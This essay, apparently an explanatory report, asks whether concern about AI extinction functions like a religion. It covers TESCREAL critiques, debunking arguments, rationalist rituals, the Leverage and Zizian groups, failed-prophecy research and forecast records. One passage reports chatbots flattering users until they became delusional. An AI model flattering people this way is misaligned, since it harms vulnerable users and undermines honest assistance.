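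Roko's basilisk is one of the most religious-looking ideas in this field, because it has a judge, a damnation, and a duty that begins when a person hears the message. But anyone who accepted the argument would try to build superintelligence as fast as possible, which is the opposite of what AI safety advocates want. It is also hard to call the idea the movement's doctrine, since the founder of LessWrong, the forum where it was posted, suppressed it.

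In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) extend the comparison to the whole field of AI. They observe that a machine as intelligent as a human always seems to lie in the future, and they call the pursuit of it a millenarian project. But a goal can seem distant for decades and still be reached. People once thought it would be a long time before a machine beat the best human Go players, and one did in 2016.

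### Do optimists and pessimists share a faith?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group optimists and pessimists together. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to help bring the Singularity about, and cosmists look forward to people merging with technology. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies are why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and that the ideologies descend from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

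Torres calls the bundle a secular religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they compare the Singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the final judgement, and the freezing of corpses for later revival to the resurrection. Torres gave up the evangelical Christianity of their childhood and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", but later turned against it. This is good evidence of what transhumanism did for Torres, but it is only one person's experience.

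This account groups the pessimists with the optimists because the pessimists began as optimists. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* describes people who wanted AGI to build a utopia among the stars, some of whom then came to fear it would destroy humanity and the utopia with it. This is broadly true of Yudkowsky, but not of the many academics who came to the worry from computer science. The philosopher Seth Lazar complained to Religion News Service that the theory leaves out the strands of AI's history that don't fit it.

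Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who wrote *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the TESCREAL label is informative. Brennan told Religion News Service that Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Torres also includes effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, in the bundle. But beliefs that both sides share cannot explain why one side wants to stop AI development and the other wants to speed it up. Brennan does concede some kinship between the two sides, comparing them to Lutherans, who Brennan says hate other kinds of Lutherans most.

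The definition of existential risk provides a better argument for the resemblance. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) criticises Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper for counting as an existential catastrophe any future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity or never spreads beyond Earth. On that reading, a million years of contented life on Earth would be a disaster of the same class as a nuclear holocaust. Advocates who reason this way measure the loss against a paradise that nobody has seen, which is something like a promised land. But one can also object to human extinction because it would kill eight billion people, and that objection does not depend on humanity settling space.

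Several popular writers have compared beliefs about AI to religious ones, often with the optimists in mind. Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who lost her faith after studying at a Bible college, has described how Kurzweil's promises of resurrection then captivated her. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker attacks both Kurzweil's promise of immortality and Yudkowsky's predictions of doom as parts of one ideology of technological salvation. Samuel's first Vox article on the subject, quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?*, is about excitement over building a superintelligent machine. She reduced the belief to three propositions, which Christianity Today reprinted: life as we know it may end soon, something might save us, and so we should stake everything on it. The same page quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,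 who suspects that much of the enthusiasm for AGI comes from "misplaced religious impulses".

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Samuel used a different word, "worldview", for the beliefs of people who warn of extinction. She found their story so complete that she could not hold it in mind alongside the rival one, in which AI is an ordinary technology that society will adapt to. She compared this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit and then like a duck. She found the sceptics' story just as totalising, so her charge applies to both sides.

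Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the pessimists' beliefs to religious ones. Thelot sets out six stages of a typical millenarian story: a corrupt present, prophecy, tribulation, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot then finds an AI version of each, but takes them from different people. Moravec and Kurzweil provide the flawed human body and the prophecy of escape from it, and Yudkowsky provides the threat to survival. Nobody has to believe all six. The pattern is also loose enough to fit real emergencies. One of Thelot's own examples of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid, and such an asteroid would be a real danger despite the resemblance.

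### What counts as a religion?

Scholars define religion in two main ways. Substantive definitions concern what people believe in. The anthropologist Edward Tylor gave the classic one in 1871, "belief in spiritual beings". AI safety doesn't meet this definition, because a superintelligence would be a physical machine running on chips. AI safety comes closer to fitting the 1966 definition by Melford Spiro, also an anthropologist, which required "superhuman beings". A superintelligence is superhuman by definition. But Spiro also required people to interact with those beings in ways their culture lays down, such as prayer and sacrifice. AI safety advocates don't worship a superintelligence or ask it for favours, and many of them want to stop anyone from building one.

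Some AI optimists come closer to religious belief. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley faith in which God "is not found, but made".

Functional definitions of religion concern what a belief does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that religion unites people into a moral community around things they hold sacred. The theologian Paul Tillich identified faith with a person's "ultimate concern", the thing that matters most to them. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's functional definition, which describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci therefore classes transhumanist groups as religious, even though their members usually call themselves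 philosophical or scientific.

Functional definitions of religion are too broad. The table applies both kinds of definition to AI safety and to two other movements that try to prevent a catastrophe.

| Criterion | AI safety | Nuclear disarmament | Climate activism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods or spirits | None | None, though many campaigners are religious | None, though some campaigners call the Earth sacred |
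| Superhuman beings | A predicted machine, which nobody worships | None | None |
| A story of the end | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nuclear war | Runaway warming and social collapse |
| A better world to come | For some, abundance and life among the stars | A world free of nuclear weapons | A society that lives within nature's limits |
| Community and shared practice | Forums, conferences, pledges to give | Marches, vigils, the Doomsday Clock | School strikes, Earth Day, refusing to fly |
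| Ultimate concern | For the most committed | For the most committed | For the most committed |

Belief in a superhuman machine is the only clear difference between AI safety and the disarmament and climate movements. On every functional criterion for a religion, all three qualify or come close. Some disarmament campaigners were literally religious. In 1980 a group of Christian pacifists broke into a factory in Pennsylvania, hammered on nose cones for nuclear warheads, and took the name Plowshares from the prophet Isaiah. Their faith had no bearing on what the warheads could do. Moynihan notes that opponents of climate policy call climate scientists fanatics in much the same way, but the accusation doesn't change how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere.

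A functional comparison can still be a useful warning about conduct. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) explains that he wanted science to do the work of religion in both government and private life. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted by Queen Mary University of London, says that people will do terrible things for something they hold sacred. This is a reason to watch what people do in the name of preventing extinction, and also what people do because they think building superintelligence will save the world.

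### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan thinks the religious comparison obscures a major change in the history of ideas. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, he argues that people have always told stories about the end of the world but could not conceive of human extinction until a few centuries ago. He says no ancient myth describes a physical universe that continues without us.

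*Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) dates the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment. Until then, European thinkers assumed that the cosmos was moral and that no species would ever be permanently lost. Geologists then found evidence of past catastrophes on Earth, scholars of population began to see humanity as one precarious species, and probability theory let people reason about distant hazards. None of these developments came from scripture, and each helped make extinction thinkable.

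The difference matters because an apocalypse has a meaning. It finally brings justice to the world, even if most people die in the process. Extinction, which Moynihan calls "the ending of sense", serves no such purpose and removes the only creatures we know of that care about justice.

If no moral order is steering events, extinction is not guaranteed either, so people can try to prevent it. A Christian who expects the Last Judgement can prepare for it but cannot prevent it, whereas someone who expects AI to cause extinction can lobby for a law against building it, and would presumably be glad to be wrong.

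According to a Religion News Service article, religious prophecies and AI warnings both tend to be conditional, with at least some people surviving if they are faithful or if they align AI with human values. In the Book of Jonah, for example, God spares the whole city of Nineveh after its people repent. The article finds a closer likeness among people who promote AI while predicting doom. Some believers find the end of the world reassuring because they are on the side of the power that will bring it about, and people who build AI may feel something similar.

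Moynihan has since qualified his view. He still thinks extinction is a distinct and modern idea, but he now finds traces of theology in the way people discuss it. Medieval theologians distinguished the orderly way in which God chooses to act from everything an all-powerful God could do, and they were frightened by the thought of what God could do. Moynihan sees a similar contrast when researchers compare an aligned superintelligence with the vast range of unaligned ones. He also sees a resemblance between the Christian millennium and the hope that an aligned machine would settle every question and bring history to a happy end. He admits that he may have strayed into such thinking himself at the end of his book on extinction. He nevertheless considers the danger very real.

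### Does a religious origin count against a belief?

Thelot writes that because the predicted apocalypse resembles earlier ones, the warnings are of less concern to policymakers and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, and the dream doesn't count for or against it.

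Philosophers had a version of this argument long before AI. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only Christian hope for the end of history in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea had its own source, because people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to every question, he argued, so they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. Moynihan suspects that something similar is happening with existential risk. If he is right, the grandest claims, such as that a single machine will decide the fate of the cosmos forever, deserve more suspicion than the plainer claim that people may lose control of powerful software.

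A critic can repair the argument by dropping the claim that religious origins make the belief false. Philosophers call the repaired version a debunking argument. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. People believe that AI may destroy humanity because of a religious inheritance or a religious need.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that people hold the belief is little or no evidence for it.

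The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The existence of a movement like this is evidence of danger only if the movement would be likelier if AI were dangerous than if it were safe, and the dispute is about how much likelier. To use invented numbers, suppose that a craving for stories about the end of the world made such a movement 90% likely in either case. Its existence would then not be evidence of danger. If the movement were instead 90% likely if AI were dangerous and 30% likely if it were safe, its existence would triple the odds of danger, and someone who had put the danger at 10% should raise that to 25%.

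Some people's beliefs about AI extinction may have a religious cause. Torres's account of the religion-shaped hole and Geraci's comparison with Japan both support this explanation, though they concern people who hoped for immortality. In LessWrong's 2016 survey of its readers, about 84% held no religious views and about 30% came from families without any. A lost personal faith is therefore an unlikely cause for nearly a third of the readers, though atheists can still inherit Christian habits of thought from the culture around them. A lifelong inheritance of this kind also doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, became alarmed in 2023, when language models had improved faster than he expected.

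The claim that people would believe in the danger whether or not it was real is harder to assess. Yudkowsky once promoted superintelligence and now fears it, which suggests that arguments can change his mind. A debunker could answer that he only exchanged one story about the end for another. Moynihan has found a similar division among Christians, who argued for centuries over whether to hasten the perfection of all things or delay it. Extreme confidence is more vulnerable to the charge than moderate worry. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel that his own figure was above 95%. It is unclear what evidence could support such precise figures about a machine that nobody has built, and an attraction to prophecy might help explain them.

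Even a successful debunking argument would only give us reason to disregard the believers' testimony. It would not show that AI is safe or weaken any other kind of evidence. Anyone can assess Wiener's argument about machines with the wrong purpose without considering his religious feelings. Observations of AI systems are also evidence. Samuel reports that some chatbots flattered users until the users became delusional, although nobody had trained the chatbots to do this, and that companies' attempts to stop the flattery did not fully work. This is a long way from extinction, but it is modest evidence that developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the aims they want.

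People can also disbelieve in AI extinction for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Most people would rather not think about the death of everyone they know, and investors in AI have further reasons to feel calm. If we discount the opinions of people who worry because those opinions may satisfy a need, we have to discount the opinions of people who reassure us for the same reason, and we are left to judge the arguments themselves.

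### Effective altruists and the "AI Messiah"

Effective altruists have raised the religious objection against themselves. One of them, in an online discussion of what they called the AI Messiah, described a familiar kind of claim, that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly and perish if we don't. People have made many such claims, and they have a terrible record. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the apocalypse. The critic asked people to notice how messianic the worry about AI looks and to start from a low estimate of the claim's probability, but not to stop worrying.

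Some replied that the estimate depends on which past claims one counts. A physicist who warned of atomic weapons in 1942 was right, and so was a doctor who warned of a pandemic in January 2020. An Aztec who heard in 1519 that strangers had landed in enormous ships would have been right to worry, even if priests had often warned wrongly that the sun would not rise. On this view, AI belongs with new technologies and foreign invasions at least as much as with the Second Coming. The critic granted that the Aztec case fitted surprisingly well. But none of these examples includes the promise of heaven on earth that made the critic suspicious.

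The record of failed prophecies is also weak evidence about extinction. If a prediction that everyone would die had come true, nobody would be left to look back on it, so any such prediction we can examine must have failed. Most religious prophets expected survivors, so their failures are still good evidence against claims to know God's timetable, but they are little help in estimating how often species destroy themselves.

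Another reply is that the resemblance to religion may point to an error in the forecast. Christianity has made the messianic story so familiar that people may be forcing AI into it, imagining a single superintelligence that arrives on one day and either saves or destroys us. On this view, the danger that many AI systems will gradually take over the economy until people no longer matter to it would attract less attention because it makes a worse story.

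The least persuasive reply was that effective altruists can justifiably be more confident than other millenarians because they think longer, invite criticism and check their forecasts. The writer who made this argument admitted that the movement, like religious fundamentalists, is willing to take strange ideas seriously. Members of most sects also believe that they reason better than outsiders, so the argument depends on how the community actually behaves and how accurate its forecasts have been.

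## Does the AI safety community behave like a religious group?

Every December, rationalists in Berkeley, California, hold a ceremony called the Secular Solstice. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical history of the community, describes the 2025 ceremony. Nearly five hundred people gathered in a music hall with a choir and a live band, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold, who describes his role in the community as that of a "village priest", invented the ceremony in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York apartment.

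Some of the community's practices clearly look religious, and its members don't hide them. But many secular groups also have songs and ceremonies. It matters more whether members can disagree with their leaders and whether they change their minds when a prediction fails.

### What researchers and reporters found

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, starting with the people and projects funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they analysed four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They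 describe an imaginary recruit, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

Ahmed described the community further in an interview on the Overthink podcast, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Its members had a canon, which included *Superintelligence* and books by Ord and MacAskill. They posted research on forums without peer review because they felt the matter was urgent, and some wondered how history would remember them. She found most of those she interviewed "very earnest", and many seemed to be looking for people with whom they could discuss these ideas without stigma. Membership was loose, and some people who wore effective altruism merchandise told her they weren't really effective altruists.

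Ahmed is a critic who considers much of the field hype, which makes her remark about earnestness somewhat more credible. But her findings would fit many political movements as well as they fit a church. She cites Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who argues that effective altruism shows outsiders its uncontroversial causes, such as animal welfare, and keeps its stranger ideas about AI at the core. Gleiberman compares this to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative American lawyers, though it also sounds like a sect that reveals its doctrine in stages. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether researchers of AI's present harms recruit and encourage one another in the same way.

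In August 2025, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz compared the community to a religion in an article called "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". He wrote about the Solstice and about Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, and described the community's concerns about AI as "near-religious". Eight days later he defended the phrase to Zack M. Davis, a rationalist who has often criticised the community. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting*, Davis objects that its members have written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. Metz replies that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to one that could destroy humanity, and that his readers need to understand that this gap exists.

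Metz was right about the gap, but most long-range technology forecasts have one, including forecasts that nothing much will happen. Davis also pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger above 50% and did not learn about it from rationalist blogs. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. That is evidence that experts disagree, and it gives no reason to attribute faith to only one side.

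In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers the reasons guests gave in public, which may differ from their actual reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that one side relies on argument and the other on faith.

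Other critics thought Metz had been too kind. SFist complained in *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) that he never mentioned the Zizians, "the probably actual cult that spun out of their group".

### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who criticised the TESCREAL label, knows of perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that developed very strange beliefs. Some of these groups did serious harm. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan interviewed ten people who had been close to such groups. Some were Brennan's friends or acquaintances, which made them unusually frank but also means that the account comes from inside the community.

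Leverage Research was an organisation of a few dozen people that Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Its researchers tried to build a complete theory of psychology, called Connection Theory. They drew diagrams of a person's goals and beliefs, and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Belief reporting alone could do damage, because someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report that they didn't love them, take the report as a discovery, and end the relationship.

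When Connection Theory failed to explain everything, the researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many researchers later came to take the occult literally, and people had to work around each other's beliefs about magic even when deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries. Researchers lived together, dated one another and received meals, therapy and housing from the organisation. It eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

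Brennan's interviewees did not blame a single leader. In the worst of Leverage's research groups, the same people were both victims and perpetrators, while other groups stayed fairly normal, including one that launched a cryptocurrency. Rationalists outside Leverage had long been wary of it. Its members apologised for their work at parties, then went to fewer parties, which isolated them further. The organisation broke up in 2019. Two years later a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of the psychological harm, and LessWrong users debated it at length.

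The Zizians were fewer, probably about a dozen people, and far more dangerous. They were vegan anarchists and transhumanists who gathered around a blogger called Ziz, and investigators have linked them to six deaths. In 2022 members allegedly attacked their landlord in California with a sword, and he shot one of them dead. Someone then shot the parents of another member in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed the landlord to death before he could testify, and three days later a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian died in a gun battle in Vermont. Brennan notes that the man accused of murdering the landlord seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading the blog.

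Brennan attributes the violence to the Zizians' obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under their version, they should always escalate when someone threatens them. If everybody knows that you will fight back at any cost, nobody gains by threatening you, so you may never have to fight. But this only works on opponents who know about the commitment and believe it. A landlord who wants his rent or a policeman who stops a car doesn't know about it, so a follower of the theory would have to start a gunfight that they are likely to lose.

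The Zizians had already broken with other rationalists. In 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others at a protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity that teaches reasoning skills. The journalist Ian Leslie reports in his newsletter that most rationalists are appalled by the killings. In April 2026, according to Religion News Service, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety condemned that attack too, and those who applauded it were opponents of AI outside the movement.

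### Why did these groups form?

Brennan thinks the trouble begins with what rationalists seem to promise newcomers. Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, imply that there is an art of thinking better and that anyone who learns it can help shape the future of humanity. This especially attracts people whose lives are going badly, who also have the fewest places to go if a group turns abusive. They hope someone will perfect their minds and give them a part in the plan, but they find ordinary people and social events such as barbecues. A smaller, more intense group may then seem to offer what they came for.

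Rationalists also admire taking ideas seriously, meaning acting on everything a belief implies, and being willing to break social rules to reach a goal. Brennan doesn't want to give up these traits, and credits them with the community's early warnings about covid and AI. But unlike the normal way of treating one's friends, which millions of people have tested, a new theory of the mind is untested. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that people who distrust ordinary experts often don't think for themselves and instead "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

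The fear of AI makes this worse. If humanity is about to die, almost any sacrifice seems justified, and people who lack the skills to help may spend years trying to repair their own minds so that they can. The leader of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp, persuaded some followers that he was a genius held back only by depression, and that curing him was therefore worth any sacrifice. He later faced allegations of rape. The Center for Applied Rationality had let him stay involved for too long, and published an account of its mistakes.

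Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs themselves did the damage, whereas scholars often treat a cult's beliefs as excuses for control that comes from isolation or lack of sleep. Yet Brennan also describes people who held the same beliefs about AI and came to no harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Residents of Benton House spent their time on jobs, driving lessons and games, while the groups that went wrong spent theirs on tense conversations about each other's motives, sometimes for ten hours at a time.

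Yudkowsky had warned about this in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult". He argued that ordinary loyalty to one's own side is enough to turn a group into a cult, even without a wicked leader or a hidden flaw in its ideas. He compared resisting this tendency to cooling a house in summer, which works only while the air conditioner is running. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky has followed his own advice fairly well, because he stays out of community organising, spends time with people who disagree with him, and seldom tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

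Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, suggests that people associate five to ten traits with cults and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. The mainstream AI safety community roughly fits that description, since it has unusual shared beliefs and a revered founder, but most of its members have outside jobs and can leave. Leverage came much closer to having all the traits.

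Nobody has measured whether rationalists produce more such groups than other subcultures of the same size. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than everyone else. That could be true of the bad workplaces and the abusive festival camp. It is harder to believe of the Zizians, a dozen people linked to six deaths, although the rest of the community had rejected them more clearly than any other group.

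### What believers do when a prophecy fails

People who expect AI safety advocates to cling to failed predictions can cite a famous book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists joined the group covertly. They reported that it had made little effort to find converts beforehand but began to seek them eagerly once the flood failed to arrive. They attributed this change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when the facts contradict a belief in which they have invested heavily. They argued that winning converts relieves the discomfort because a belief seems truer when more people share it.

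On that theory, a missed date for superintelligence should make advocates louder, but the story behind the theory is largely false. For *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's papers, including a box only recently opened to researchers, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Martin's followers wrote to magazines, planned a book and tried to convert teenagers who came to the house. The psychologists also counted the same behaviour differently depending on when it happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. When Martin lectured an airman for an hour and a half on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive as expected, the psychologists cited it as an example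 of the group's new zeal.

They had also influenced the events they described. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, then went outside and begged her chief follower, Charles Laughead, to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing, in a speech that became a classic illustration of dissonance. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote a message explaining that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. Kelly reports that she later recanted and the group dissolved.

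Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect in other groups. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, found that they recruited less after each failure. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group, and that scholars missed this because surviving sects are easier to find and study. Other scholars of new religions still think that survival is common. A reader's comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that the psychologists themselves behaved as their theory predicts, because they distorted the evidence when events contradicted their expectations and then spent years winning converts to the theory.

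Kelly's work removes a reason to expect AI safety advocates to ignore failed forecasts. It also weakens a common defence of them. If even flying-saucer cults often give up when their predictions fail, responding to evidence doesn't prove that a group is unlike a religion.

### How have the forecasts turned out?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI are too vague and distant to check. The same is true of many warnings. But some advocates have named dates, and in 2024 Ahmed asked whether those who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would have "some new excuse" when the time was up. That deadline falls between 2027 and 2029, but older forecasts give some idea of what to expect.

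Yudkowsky's early forecasting record is poor. Besides predicting a singularity by 2021, he wrote in 1999 that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) before 2015. In 2001 he expected his own institute to create an AI smarter than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. None of these events happened. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected these forecasts in 2022 and argued that readers should defer less to Yudkowsky's current estimates.

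By then Yudkowsky had long disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and he had become reluctant to give dates. But he still expected humanity to die before long, and had changed only the cause, from nanotechnology to AI. These forecasts fit the religion claim better than any others in this section.

Yudkowsky did better on a narrower question. In 2021 he argued about the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother change. Both estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Neither man had thought this likely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability. Someone who had trusted them equally beforehand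 should therefore have favoured his view of that question by about two to one afterwards, though the result is little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with a mostly rationalist team in April 2025. In its scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. When it was published, the team already thought this was somewhat faster than the most likely course. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. In spring 2026, after coding agents had improved faster than the team expected, it moved its estimates earlier again.

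Prophets who change their date for the end of the world usually move it later. The *AI 2027* team moved its forecast for the arrival of superintelligence both earlier and later as the evidence changed, as an honest forecaster would. However, evidence about when superintelligence will arrive can't easily show whether it would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky has one more forecast outstanding, a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid him $100 upfront because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. If people are still here in 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. The sum is small, but the bet sets a date and a penalty for being wrong, which few prophets have accepted.

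Organisations close to the community have also published results that make AI seem less alarming. METR, a research group that grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, is known for finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months. In 2025 METR also ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Metz cited the study in his argument with Davis. A group that only wanted to spread fear of AI's power would have had good reason not to publish that result.

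### Disagreement inside the community

Insiders disagree enormously about how likely catastrophe is. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, divided the argument for catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Among his reviewers, Nate Soares put the probability at at least 77%, Garfinkel at 0.4%, and David Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, at 0.00002%. A year later Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

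Members can also criticize the founder in public. The economist Robin Hanson, who once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, debated the intelligence explosion with him in 2008 and still thinks a sudden AI takeover is very unlikely. Rationalists still invite him to their events. In March 2023 Quintin Pope posted a long rebuttal of Yudkowsky's argument that AI will probably kill everyone on LessWrong itself, and readers heavily upvoted it. Later that year Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

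*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes their field had made. Some doubted the standard story, in which one AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and worried more about inequality or the slow decay of institutions. The mistakes the experts named included insularity, reliance on theoretical arguments and a lack of independent thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and that in escaping academia's problems they may have lost some of its strengths. Jobs and friendships in such a small community can depend on the same few people, so a junior researcher may find it harder to disagree than Hanson does.

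Some of the pressure to conform has little to do with AI. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of sketches of life in the Bay Area community, describes a man called Adrian who likes to talk about consciousness and to think in parables and free association. He stopped bringing up consciousness at parties after getting too many strange looks. He also learned to disguise how he arrived at his ideas, because LessWrong's users expect a different style of reasoning.

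## Did people worried about AI help to create the AI companies?

Several people who feared superintelligence later started, funded or joined the companies that are trying to build it. Duncan writes that former members of the rationalist community now work in the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. One version of the marketing claim is that people worried about AI helped to create the AI companies. How much they mattered at the start differs between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

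### DeepMind

Shane Legg was thinking about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. He wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize. He met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer. In 2010 the two men founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI.

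Few investors would pay for that in 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, and Hassabis and Legg spoke that August at its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, whose firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million in their company.

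Thiel doesn't seem to have invested in DeepMind out of fear of AI. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable with the company partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, both feared AI and invested in DeepMind. A physicist's blog post, Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), describes him telling a conference in Copenhagen that machines superior to humans would wipe us out. In the LessWrong exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said he wasn't in the first round of funding but joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting one of the accounts that name him and Thiel as DeepMind's funders. He also served as a director of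 DeepMind on behalf of its investors, according to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the charity that later called for a pause.

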